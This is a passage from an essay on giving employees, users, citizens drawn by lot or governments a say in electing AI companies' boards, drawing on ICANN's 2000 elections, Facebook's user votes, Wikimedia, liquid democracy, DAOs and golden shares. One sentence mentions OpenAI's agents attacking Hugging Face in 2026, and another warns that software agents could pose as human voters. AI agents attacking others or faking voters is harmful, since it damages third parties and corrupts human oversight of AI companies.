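The best-known American proposal is the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40 percent of their directors. Congress did not pass it. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act, also introduced in 2018, would have let employees elect a third of the directors of listed companies.

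Under Warren's rule, employees would elect three of Anthropic's seven directors (40 percent of seven, rounded up). If the trust kept its four seats, the founders could no longer elect any directors, even with 50.1 percent of the vote.

No comparable bill for AI companies seems to have been introduced in 2025 or 2026. In public letters, employees have asked for safe ways to raise concerns and for government help in slowing development, not for board seats. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address the first request by forbidding retaliation against people who report security vulnerabilities or legal violations involving AI. It would be easier to enact than codetermination because it would not change who controls companies. Employees would therefore still depend on directors chosen by others to act on their reports.

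## Directors elected by users

Letting employees elect directors would still leave everyone outside the company without a vote. Users are the most obvious outsiders to include, and three technical organizations have given theirs some kind of vote. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, let internet users worldwide elect five directors in 2000. Facebook let users vote on its rules, but not its directors, in 2009 and 2012. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, still fills some board seats through elections among contributors.

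### ICANN's worldwide election

ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers) began work in 1998, as the United States government was giving up direct control of the internet's naming system. The founding plan set aside nine of the 19 board seats for ordinary users. At first, the board wanted users to elect a council that would choose these directors. After protests, it agreed in March 2000 to let users directly elect five of the nine, one for each region of the world.

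Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could vote, according to CBS News. Voters had to register on ICANN's website by the end of July. ICANN then sent each of them an identification number by post, which they had to enter online by 8 September. In the first ten days of October they ranked the candidates online. If nobody had a majority of first choices, the software eliminated the last-placed candidate and transferred those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until a candidate had a majority.

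ICANN wanted at least 5,000 members and expected at most about 20,000 registrations. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), an independent review by ten research teams, counts 176,837 registrations, almost a fifth of them duplicates or otherwise invalid. Asia and the Pacific accounted for 59 percent of the applications. Many applicants never received ICANN's letter or never used the number in it, so only 76,183 people became eligible to vote.

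The membership figures below come from ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and the votes come from the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. The observer from the Carter Center, an American nonprofit that usually observes national elections, had also helped ICANN design this election. He concedes that this part of his work was not truly independent observation.

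| Region | Eligible members | Votes | Turnout | Winner | Who nominated the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 315 | 130 | 41% | Nii Quaynor | ICANN's committee |
| Asia and Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% | Masanobu Katoh | ICANN's committee |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% | Andy Müller-Maguhn | Members |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% | Ivan Moura Campos | ICANN's committee |
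| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% | Karl Auerbach | Members |
| Total | 76,183 | 34,035 | 45% | | |

Four of the winners had a majority of first-choice votes. Auerbach started with 1,075 votes, or 31 percent, and needed transfers from eliminated candidates. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) reports that Quaynor won with 67 votes and Katoh with 13,913. Each got one seat because ICANN's bylaws required directors from every region.

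### Mobilization and a weak voter roll

On 22 May 2000, ICANN had 338 members from Japan. A campaign group had officially launched there four days earlier, with strong support from a government ministry. Many of its member companies emailed their employees, first to urge them to register and later to tell them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo! Japan linked to the group's website, which warned that the country might lose its place on the board. By 31 July, 38,931 people in Japan had registered. China's internet registry apparently responded with a prize draw for a free computer, and Chinese registrations rose from 71 to 33,670 in twelve days. The rush overloaded ICANN's servers and kept an unknown number of people elsewhere from registering.

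The Japanese campaigners said afterwards that they had checked the rules and found nothing against what they did. They were probably right, and Japanese employers and unions had long told people how to vote in other elections. But a vote cast on an employer's instructions is poor evidence of what users want. In Germany the press and established user groups did most of the mobilizing, which seems healthier. Registration was still lopsided, with 20,475 in Germany and 2,150 in Britain, and a German won the European seat.

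Mobilization in one country also affected who could stand in another. Candidates whom ICANN had not nominated needed endorsements from 2 percent of their region's members, so as more people joined in Japan, candidates from smaller places in the region needed more endorsements. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 and missed the ballot by three. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not explain why he needed 768, since 2 percent of the region's 38,246 members is 765. The Carter Center gives a slightly larger membership, 38,397, 2 percent of which rounds up to 768. ICANN's thresholds for the other four regions also match the Carter Center's figures, so ICANN probably calculated the thresholds before it removed some members from the roll.

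The voter roll was unreliable. ICANN's letters were supposed to confirm that each voter was a real person with an address, but families share addresses, so one person with several email accounts could register several times. People in Asia apparently registered others in batches and may have voted on their behalf. The Carter Center (2000) saw no pattern of deliberate manipulation in its limited monitoring, but the later review could not estimate how much fraud there had been. Some people were reassured because they thought nobody cared enough about ICANN to steal its election, but an AI company could not assume the same about its own.

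### A ballot that the board mostly wrote

ICANN's board appointed a nominating committee, which named 18 candidates in August 2000 (Olavsrud, 2000, *ICANN Taps Nominees*). Each region's ballot had at most seven places. The committee chose first, so it decided how many were left for candidates nominated by members. In Europe, it filled five of the seven. ICANN had proposed requiring member-nominated candidates to collect endorsements from 10 percent of a region's members, and cut this to 2 percent only after critics objected that nobody would qualify.

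Although the committee controlled the ballot, candidates it had not chosen won in Europe and North America. Müller-Maguhn, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, won 52 percent of the European vote. Auerbach, another fierce critic of ICANN, won in North America. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study suggests that resentment of the committee's choices may have helped candidates like them. An outsider can win with only one open place on the ballot if voters are unhappy and have heard of the candidate. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, the committee's candidates won easily.

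### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

ICANN never held elections for the other four seats. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, argued for reform in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002). nettime's_roving_reporter (2002) quotes him as calling the election of directors from a worldwide membership "noble but deeply unrealistic". The board agreed the next month. In a resolution included in ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002), it doubted that global online elections could be fair, representative or affordable with an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". ICANN later abolished the users' seats, and a nominating committee began choosing directors for the wider public. A committee doesn't need a worldwide list of voters, and it can check candidates' qualifications.

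The events of 2000 support the board's worry about verification, but the board also rejected a narrower electorate. A study committee had proposed letting domain name holders elect some directors, according to Pelerin's *ICANN Board Spurns Democratic Elections*. Domain holders are easier to identify than internet users in general, though they are a small and unusual group. The directors who rejected the plan also had an interest in the outcome, since two of the five winners in 2000 had campaigned against the way ICANN was run. CircleID's *A Closed And Secret Process Is Not The Answer To Reform* argues that the elected directors had tried to open ICANN to public view and were not the problem it needed to solve.

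### Facebook's 30 percent rule

Facebook promised its users in 2009 that a vote on its governing documents would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active users took part. It held three votes.

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million | Followed the result |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | Ignored the result |
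| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 300 million | Ignored the result |

In 2009, about three quarters of voters preferred Facebook's new documents to the old ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook waived the turnout threshold and adopted them. It also talked of lowering the threshold for future votes, but it was still 30 percent three years later. Facebook did not follow the result of the second vote, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

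Facebook's proposals in the third vote included an end to binding user votes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reports that 589,141 people, or 88 percent of voters, wanted to keep the existing documents, while 79,731 supported the changes. The result would have been binding only if about 450 times as many people had voted, so Facebook treated it as advice and abolished the voting system.

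With a billion users, Facebook's 30 percent turnout threshold would have left it free to make a change even if 299 million people voted against it and none voted in favour. A turnout threshold can also reward supporters of a change for abstaining. Suppose 25 percent of users oppose a change and 6 percent support it. If they all vote, turnout is 31 percent and the opponents win a binding vote. If the supporters abstain, turnout falls to 25 percent and the company can go ahead. Requiring a minimum number of votes for the winning side instead removes that incentive, because abstaining doesn't reduce the opponents' vote count.

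Facebook also chose the user count on which it based the 30 percent threshold. DW notes that people could count as active users without visiting facebook.com. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected that the threshold and the one-week voting deadline were hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

Schrage, a Facebook vice president, said the company had told users about the last vote through emails and their news feeds. He had a point about the turnout, since people who vote on whether to keep voting are unlikely to be typical of a billion users. But Facebook's rule let the company do as it liked when turnout was low, even though low turnout only makes it uncertain what the majority wants. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre"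 and suspected that its purpose was to ward off criticism.

### Wikimedia's contributors and their board

Wikimedia gives votes to people who have an account with a record of edits to Wikipedia or its sister projects, including some recent ones. This makes fake voters harder to create than at Facebook and favours people who know the organization, but it leaves out people who only read Wikipedia, who are nearly all of its users.

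Voters rank the candidates for trustee, Wikimedia's term for a director, under the single transferable vote, which extends ICANN's method to several seats. If two seats are open, a candidate with more than a third of the votes is certain to win one, and any votes beyond that threshold pass to the voters' next choices. The threshold is the same in cumulative voting. A large enough minority of contributors can therefore elect a trustee if its members rank the same person first.

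The Wikimedia Foundation's sitting trustees appoint new board members, so winning the vote does not automatically put a candidate on the board. The foundation's rules give the board authority over all aspects of the selection. The board's Governance Committee also appoints the members of the committee that runs the elections.

In 2025 these powers caused a dispute. *The BoT bump* (Soni, 2025) reports that twelve people applied and six were shortlisted. On 1 October the foundation changed its rules for reviewing candidates. Two days later the board announced that only four candidates would be on the ballot, a decision the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) described as unanimous. Voting began on 8 October without Ravan Al-Taie and Lane Rasberry. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reports that the Governance Committee had recommended removing them. Protests and calls for a boycott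 followed. Both articles appeared in *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's contributors. It disclosed that the dispute involved a member of its team and kept that person out of the reporting.

The board's letter did not explain what was wrong with either candidate. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* found that the new review covered risks to the foundation's reputation, finances and operations, and allowed "subjective criteria like a candidate's judgment". It also called the reason for vetting candidates before the vote reasonable, since a board that vets them afterwards may have to overrule the voters.

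A board that refuses to seat a winner has to face everyone who voted for that person. It can avoid that embarrassment by removing the candidate from the ballot a few days before the vote, but then nobody learns how much support the candidate had. Background checks can turn up things that a board should not publish, but an outside panel could review the evidence in private and confirm that the grounds were serious.

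Wikimedia may soon further restrict who can run for its board. Criteria proposed in 2026 would exclude ordinary contributors by requiring extensive experience on boards or in community offices, according to The Signpost (2026).

### Who would count as a user of an AI company

An AI company would first have to decide which users could vote. Some people pay for a subscription, others use a free account, and many more use a model through another company's product, perhaps without knowing who made it. Limiting the vote to subscribers would give the company a payment record to check, but it would also let people buy votes for the price of a subscription. If a bank bought 50,000 accounts for its staff, each with a vote, it could do what the Japanese employers did in 2000.

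An AI company would have to guard against votes cast by software agents, as well as the duplicate registrations that worried ICANN. Agents can open accounts, hold plausible conversations for months and then vote, so a record of activity is no longer good evidence that a voter is human. They could also build up the edit history needed to pass a Wikimedia-style test. Checking identity documents would stop much of this, but many users would reasonably refuse to show an AI company their passports in order to vote. An outside body could do the checking and tell the company only that each voter was a different person.

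Low turnout increases these risks. ICANN's 45 percent turnout counts only people who had already registered and activated their membership. The Carter Center estimates that hundreds of millions of people could have registered, which means that less than 0.04 percent of them voted. At Facebook's December 2012 turnout, an AI company with a billion users would get about 670,000 votes, and about 335,000 would be enough to win a two-way race. A government, a large employer or a popular online personality might find that many supporters. The company itself might too, since it could show its preferred message to every user. Delegating votes to better-informed people, or choosing voters by lot, could reduce the problem.

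The company would also decide who could stand for election, unless its rules assigned that decision to someone else. ICANN's 2 percent test is a useful precedent, but at a company with a billion users it would require 20 million endorsements per candidate. A fixed number, such as 20,000 verified users spread over several countries, would be more realistic.

In all three cases the organization could change the rules without its users' consent. An AI company registered in Delaware could prevent this by giving an association of users a special share like the one Anthropic's trust holds. The board could not reduce the share's rights without the association's consent. This would protect the users' seat from the company, but the association would still need fair elections to keep an organized group from capturing the seat.

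### People affected by models they never use

An election among users excludes people who don't use the product, even if it harms them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the victims could be harmed whether or not they had an OpenAI account. Someone who loses a job to a model, or whose hospital is attacked by a criminal using it, may never have used the model themselves.

Users' interests can also conflict with those of such people. A programmer who wants a better coding model gains from an early release, while most of the harm from its misuse falls on strangers. Users may want fewer refusals and lower prices, which the company's commercial managers also want. A board elected entirely by users might therefore treat safety much as one elected by shareholders would, though it would probably pay closer attention to privacy and to chatbots that mislead the people who rely on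 them.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study defined the public more broadly, including people who might use the internet one day. It argued that people affected by an organization's decisions should take part in them or be represented, and that ICANN's "technical" decisions were often policy decisions. This argument from legitimacy applies at least as strongly to a company deciding whether to release a powerful model. The Carter Center thought that even the flawed election of 2000 had made ICANN more legitimate to users, since candidates and voters accepted the results without serious complaint. But some Europeans consulted for the study thought the turnout was too low to give the winners a mandate. A company could also cite a vote by 0.07 percent of its users to argue that it needed no regulation.

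### One director with access to the papers

A director elected by users could do some good even with a weak mandate, because directors can see things that outsiders cannot. Auerbach (2002) writes in *Diary*, a public account of his time on ICANN's board, that directors received most of the resolutions for the meeting of 14 March 2002 only a few hours in advance, and that the public had not seen them at all. At that meeting, the board turned against further elections. Auerbach was a partisan witness because he wanted the elections to continue, but ICANN's other directors could have disputed his account. Without it, users might not have heard about how the board handled the resolutions.

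A director of an AI company would have less freedom to publish. Directors owe the company confidentiality, and a description of how a model helps with cyberattacks could cause harm. But Auerbach's complaint was about procedure, and a director could similarly tell users that the board had received the safety test results the night before it approved a release, without saying what the tests found. The company's rules would have to explicitly permit such statements, or its lawyers would probably advise against them.

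This argument supports giving users one or two seats, not a majority. A single director could not stop a release or force one through. An organized group that captured the seat could still learn the company's secrets, so the identity checks would matter even for one seat.

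## Delegated votes and electors drawn by lot

Few users of an AI model would study the candidates for its maker's board, and the tiny turnouts at ICANN and Facebook suggest that most wouldn't vote at all. Delegated voting lets users give their votes to someone who will study the candidates. Sortition, or selection by lottery, picks a small group and gives them the time and information to do the same.

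### How a delegated vote travels

Shareholders already appoint proxies, but an ordinary proxy cannot pass the vote to someone else. In liquid democracy a proxy can, as *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) explains. Suppose Ana gives her vote to Ben, a programmer, and Ben passes both their votes to Carla, a safety researcher. Carla then casts three votes. Ana and Ben don't have to study the candidates, and Ana doesn't need to know who Carla is.

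Ana can withdraw her vote at any time. If she votes directly, Carla is left with two votes. If Ben votes directly instead, he casts Ana's vote as well as his own, and Carla casts only her own.

If Ana's vote has been delegated to Carla and Carla gives hers to Ana, the delegations form a cycle and neither of them votes. *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (Christoff, 2017) treats cycles as one of the two main problems with delegated voting. Software can prevent them by refusing any delegation that would close a loop. The concentration of votes in a few delegates is harder to prevent, because thousands of people can independently choose the same well-known delegate.

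### When eleven voters beat one expert

The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard argument for letting many people vote in 1785. His jury model assumes two options, one of which is correct. Each of n voters, an odd number, picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

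where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For five voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683.

| Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

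If everyone could delegate to one person who is right 70 percent of the time, a group of five voters should do so. A group of eleven should vote for themselves instead, even though each of them is a worse judge than the delegate.

This depends heavily on the voters judging independently. If all eleven follow the same newsletter on half of their decisions, and the newsletter is also right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 68 percent of the time, and the delegate is again the better choice. Shared news and conversations with colleagues have the same effect, and so would asking the same chatbot about the candidates. Delegation also reduces the number of independent judgments, because a delegate chosen by eleven people casts eleven votes based on one opinion.

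The model also requires each voter to be right more often than not. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about a quarter of the time. The model also assumes that all voters want the same thing, which isn't true when one wants a cheaper AI model and another wants a slower release.

### Experiments with delegation

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that a finite group with some known experts can always improve on universal voting by delegating, provided that some of the other voters know almost nothing. But the group has to delegate sparingly. In a group with one expert who is right 70 percent of the time and four others whose accuracy is anywhere between 50 and 70 percent, universal voting is right 71.7 percent of the time. If the others delegate only when their own information is very poor, which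 happens about a fifth of the time, the figure rises to 73.1 percent. If they always delegate, it falls to 70 percent.

Alessandra Casella of Columbia University and other economists tested vote delegation with 300 participants in groups of five or fifteen. Each group had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Participants received a hint and the probability that it was correct, and could then vote or delegate to an expert. They delegated two to three and a half times as often as was optimal in theory. In other rounds they could abstain instead of delegating, and they abstained about as often as they should have.

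The methods gave the same answer in most rounds, so the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The economists therefore resampled the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at decisions where delegation and universal voting disagreed. Universal voting was right more often in 70 percent of the simulations for groups of five and in 67 percent for groups of fifteen.

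Perhaps seeing the numbers had misled people. Someone with a 55 percent hint might see an expert with 70 percent and delegate, without considering that others were doing the same. In a second experiment, nobody knew exactly how accurate anyone was. The 550 participants, recruited online, watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged which way some of them were drifting. Delegation still did worse than universal voting, in 87 percent of the simulations for groups of five and 95 percent for a group of 125. Individuals in the largest groups were right only about 56 percent of the time, but their group decisions were right at least 90 percent of the time.

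On this evidence, people who know little would do better to abstain than to delegate. That advice is less convincing when voters have different interests, because the better informed may not want the same things as the people who leave the decision to them. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates a vote on local projects in the Swiss city of Aarau, using data from 222 survey respondents. When the less expert half abstains, a free clothes exchange and a boules project lose their funding, although 64 percent of their support had come from that half.

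The experiments also assigned delegated votes to experts at random, whereas real voters can choose someone they know. Mooers and colleagues describe an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which group members knew one another and tended to delegate to more competent people. Delegation still did not significantly increase the share of correct answers.

### The German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and looser copyright, let its members propose and vote on policies through a platform called LiquidFeedback. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. Votes were published under pseudonyms, so members could check how their delegates voted.

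*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Most voters received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" received a great many. Only 38 people ever held more than 100, and the inequality grew over time.

Removing every delegated vote would have left 84.9 percent of the results unchanged. Super-voters mostly sided with the majority, and they reversed a result in only about one of every three votes where they could have. Kling and colleagues suggest that public voting and the risk of losing delegations restrained them, but warn that this restraint may not last. These polls were also about party policy, and someone who wants to control the board of a trillion-dollar company has much more reason to use a temporary majority.

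Before members delegated their votes, they had voted the same way as their future delegates only 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two random users. Members may have cared more about a delegate's knowledge or reputation than about shared opinions. Many users left the platform after the party debated whether super-voters were democratic, so concentrated voting power can damage a system's legitimacy even when it rarely changes the outcome.

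### SingularityNET and votes by the token

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) govern the largest sums by delegated vote. Their members vote with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. Anyone can usually buy more tokens, and so more votes, so the tokens resemble shares more than ballots. Google tried delegated voting among its staff for three years, but only on minor communal matters.

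SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services and aims to build artificial general intelligence outside the big companies, has let its token holders vote on major decisions. In an earlier vote, they approved a move from the Ethereum blockchain towards another, Cardano. AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano* reports more than 90 percent support from "187,794,269 members", which must mean tokens. SingularityNET had created a billion tokens, so holders voted with roughly a fifth of them.

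In April 2024 the holders voted on merging their token, AGIX, with those of two other AI projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The rule was "one token one vote", with equal weight for tokens on either blockchain, according to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* (Benjamin, 2024) reports that "a significant majority" approved, but gives no turnout. It adds that SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, would lead the new alliance and that the three organizations would stay separate. Neither vote chose the people who run SingularityNET.

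The share of the vote that its largest holders cast does not seem to be public. Blockchain records identify addresses rather than people, so even a complete list would not show who controlled the result. An exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address, and one rich holder can use a hundred.

Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) gives more precise figures for Fetch.ai's parallel vote on the merger, with 99.55 percent in favour and a turnout of 43.79 percent, just above the required 40 percent. Holders voted with about 242 million tokens. A single holder with 21 million of those could have defeated the proposal by staying away, because turnout would have fallen below the threshold, but would have lost badly by voting no. Facebook's turnout threshold similarly gave opponents a reason not to vote.

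The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, a study of three other DAOs published that year by Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer, also found that a few addresses held most of the power, although they rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted. The Pirate Party had a similar experience, but *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* points out that large holders and ordinary users can have opposing interests, and that only large holders can swing a vote alone.

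Low turnout reduces the number of votes needed to swing a result. In one ballot reported in IOTA's *VOTE RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT*, 84.53 percent approved a plan for a network fund, but participation was only 7.259 percent. If a simple majority decided, someone with about 5 percent of all tokens who had not voted could have reversed the result by voting no.

Many DAO votes are also one-sided. DefiLlama's *SingularityDAO* lists eleven proposals, all of which passed, at SingularityNET's sister organization for crypto investments. But delegates can refuse the people in charge. In 2026 the representatives who vote on behalf of Cardano's token holders turned down a request for about $2 million for the Cardano Foundation's annual summit. Protos' *Cardano holders cancel own summit after rejecting $2M funding request* reports that 65.21 percent supported the request, which needed 66.67 percent, and that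 the foundation cancelled the event.

### Taking back a vote at Solana

A close vote on the Solana blockchain in August 2026 shows why the right to withdraw a delegated vote matters. The vote was on whether to cut the creation of new tokens faster. Many holders entrust their tokens to validators, the operators who process transactions, and the validators vote for them unless the holders object. Validators earn some of their income from new tokens, so they had a financial interest that their delegators did not always share.

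Crowdfund Insider's *Solana (SOL) Double-Disinflation Proposal SGP-0002 Narrowly Passes* reports about 176.29 million tokens in favour, 66.19 million against and 20.63 million abstaining, on a turnout of 60.7 percent. Abstentions counted towards the total, so support was 67.001 percent, just above the required two thirds. Solana Compass reports that the proposal was losing by 58 million tokens with 70 minutes left, and quotes an analyst who thinks it would have failed if some holders had not overridden their validators. A validator linked to the Kraken exchange also switched most of a large block of votes from no to yes.

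EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* cites an estimate that the proposal would have failed, with 66.65 percent support, under an earlier version of the voting software that had a flaw affecting holders' own ballots. A company that let users take back their votes would need an outside body to test how it counted them.

### Drawing electors by lot

Sortition usually starts with invitations to several thousand randomly chosen people. Those who accept form a pool, and a second lottery fills the places. This lottery is stratified, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. If a fifth of adults are over 65, stratification fixes their number at 20 in a group of 100. A plain lottery would also pick 20 on average, but the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so 12 or 28 would be unremarkable.

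Stratification also corrects for some differences between volunteers and everyone else. Suppose 40 percent of the population has a degree, but 700 of the 1,000 people who accept do. The organizers give 40 of the 100 places to graduates and 60 to the others, so a graduate in the pool has about a 6 percent chance of selection and a non-graduate has a 20 percent chance. They cannot correct for every difference, such as whether people who distrust AI companies are especially keen to come or especially likely to think it a waste of time. Paying members and covering childcare should bring in people who would otherwise refuse.

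*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways of using sortition in an AI company's governance. Randomly chosen members of the public could sit on an oversight board, or a body drawn by lot could elect the board from a list of nominees, which the paper calls "perhaps a more palatable option". Elected officials such as state governors could draw up the list. Two or three board members could also be required to vote as a public poll or citizens' assembly directs.

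For a board of directors, drawing electors by lot to choose the directors seems better than drawing the directors themselves by lot. Directors have to question engineers and managers for years, and a good lottery will pick many people who can't or don't want to do that. Choosing between candidates is more like serving on a jury and takes a few weekends.

### A hundred citizens and a slate

Suppose a company's founding documents reserve two board seats for candidates elected by citizens drawn by lot. An independent body draws 100 citizens, and three nominators each put forward candidates. The citizens spend one weekend learning what the board does and how the company tests its models. They question the candidates on a second weekend and vote by secret ballot on a third.

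They rank four candidates under the single transferable vote, which Wikimedia also uses. With two seats and 100 ballots, 34 votes guarantee a seat.

| Candidate | First choices | After one elimination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | 34 | 34 | Elected |
| Former company executive | 28 | 31 | Not elected |
| Former drug regulator | 26 | 35 | Elected |
| Consumer advocate | 12 | – | Eliminated |

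The engineer reaches 34 at once. Nobody else does, so the consumer advocate, in last place, drops out. Nine of her supporters ranked the regulator next and three ranked the executive, so the regulator rises to 35 and wins the second seat. If each citizen had marked only one name, the executive would have won that seat with 28 votes, because the regulator and the advocate would have split the votes of people who wanted an outsider.

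To make the result binding, the company could give a trust a special share like the one Anthropic's trust holds, and require the trustees to vote for the winners. Seger and colleagues suggest a similar trust, run by a representative sample of the public and holding a share that can outvote all the others. A trust would need much less power than that to elect two directors.

Removing a director is more awkward, because the 100 citizens disband after the vote and can't dismiss one who ignores them. The company could draw a new panel every year and let it dismiss either director, after hearing from both directors and from staff who disagree with them. A new panel would have no loyalty to the previous panel's choices, but it would have to learn everything from the beginning.

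### What citizens' assemblies could decide

In 2004, 160 citizens of British Columbia, drawn by lot, spent most of a year studying how the Canadian province should elect its legislature. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote. The government had promised a referendum on whatever they proposed, so the final decision rested with voters. In 2005 almost 58 percent of voters supported the change, but it needed 60 percent to pass.

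Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a judge as chair, advised parliament in 2017 to relax the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Voters made the binding decision in 2018, when 66 percent approved repealing the ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them immediately and weakened others.

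These assemblies show that ordinary people can learn a technical subject and reach a clear recommendation. They are weaker evidence that ordinary people would elect good board members, because the assemblies judged policies rather than people, and a candidate who makes a good impression at a weekend meeting may still do the job badly.

AI companies have consulted the public with even less commitment. Meta worked with Stanford University to have more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One of these projects, described in *Report InclusiveAI*, compared different types of ballot and tested equal voting power against a very unequal split. That same year, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model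 on them. It later added one principle about disability rights, based on the exercise, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

In each of these consultations, the company chose the question and was not bound by the answers. None concerned who should sit on the company's board. But the consultations do show that a company can reach a varied group of people around the world at little cost relative to its budget.

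### Popular delegates, purchased tokens and the people who write the briefing

A delegated system is an obvious target for capture, because a few delegates hold many votes and everyone can find out who they are. A company could offer them early access to its models, consulting work or flattering attention. Limits would help somewhat, such as capping each delegate at 1 percent of the votes and having delegations expire each year, so that people who have lost interest do not keep a delegate in power. A popular delegate could still get around the cap by asking followers to delegate their votes to allies.

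When votes come with tokens, a rich outsider can bypass the delegates and buy control, or even gain it briefly with borrowed funds. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few moments, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a DAO called Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of its funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Requiring people to hold tokens for months before voting would have prevented that attack, but it wouldn't stop a buyer who was willing to wait. Tokens are a poor way to give the public a say in an AI company because they mostly add another kind of shareholder.

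Defenders of sortition reply that nobody can lobby electors before the lottery picks them. If 200 million adults are eligible for 100 places, each has a one in two million chance of selection, so lobbying them individually is futile. Venetian nobles similarly chose their head of state, the doge, through ten alternating rounds of lotteries and votes from 1268 until 1797, which made it hard for any family to know whom to bribe. The protection lasts only until the final draw, so an AI company's panel would need to keep its members' names private until after the vote, as some courts do with jurors.

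Capture can also happen earlier, during recruitment. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly disclosed that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of visiting randomly chosen homes. They joined after the abortion vote and so could not have affected it, but an outside auditor should still check any lottery that chooses directors.

The people who prepare the slate and the briefing have more influence than a dishonest recruiter. If the nominators in the example had offered three former executives and the advocate, the citizens could have voted fairly and still elected at least one executive. Using several independent nominators would make it harder to steer the result, as would a rule letting 60 of the 100 citizens reject the whole list and ask for another.

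A one-sided briefing would also undermine the argument from the jury model, because the citizens would all hear the same experts and read the same documents. If all the experts came from the company, the panel might mostly repeat the company's opinion. The company's critics should therefore choose some of the speakers, and the citizens should be able to call others. Members would also look up the candidates at home, quite possibly by asking the company's own chatbot.

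## Votes held by governments and by investors worldwide

The public could have a say in who runs an AI company through a government. This is more familiar than choosing citizens by lot, which is untried, and some governments own shares that give them special rights over a company. More ambitious proposals would divide the votes among several countries or sell them to investors anywhere in the world.

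### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share is a single share that gives its holder, usually a government, a veto or a right to appoint directors. Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer lets it block a takeover, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The United States got its first golden share, in U.S. Steel, in June 2025, when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company.

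The share carries no claim on profits and never expires. According to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions, including closing or idling existing plants, moving jobs abroad, relocating the headquarters, buying competitors, and cutting the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest.

The company's charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes a clause that requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The clause therefore treats Trump differently from his successors, although the White House said the share belonged to whoever was president.

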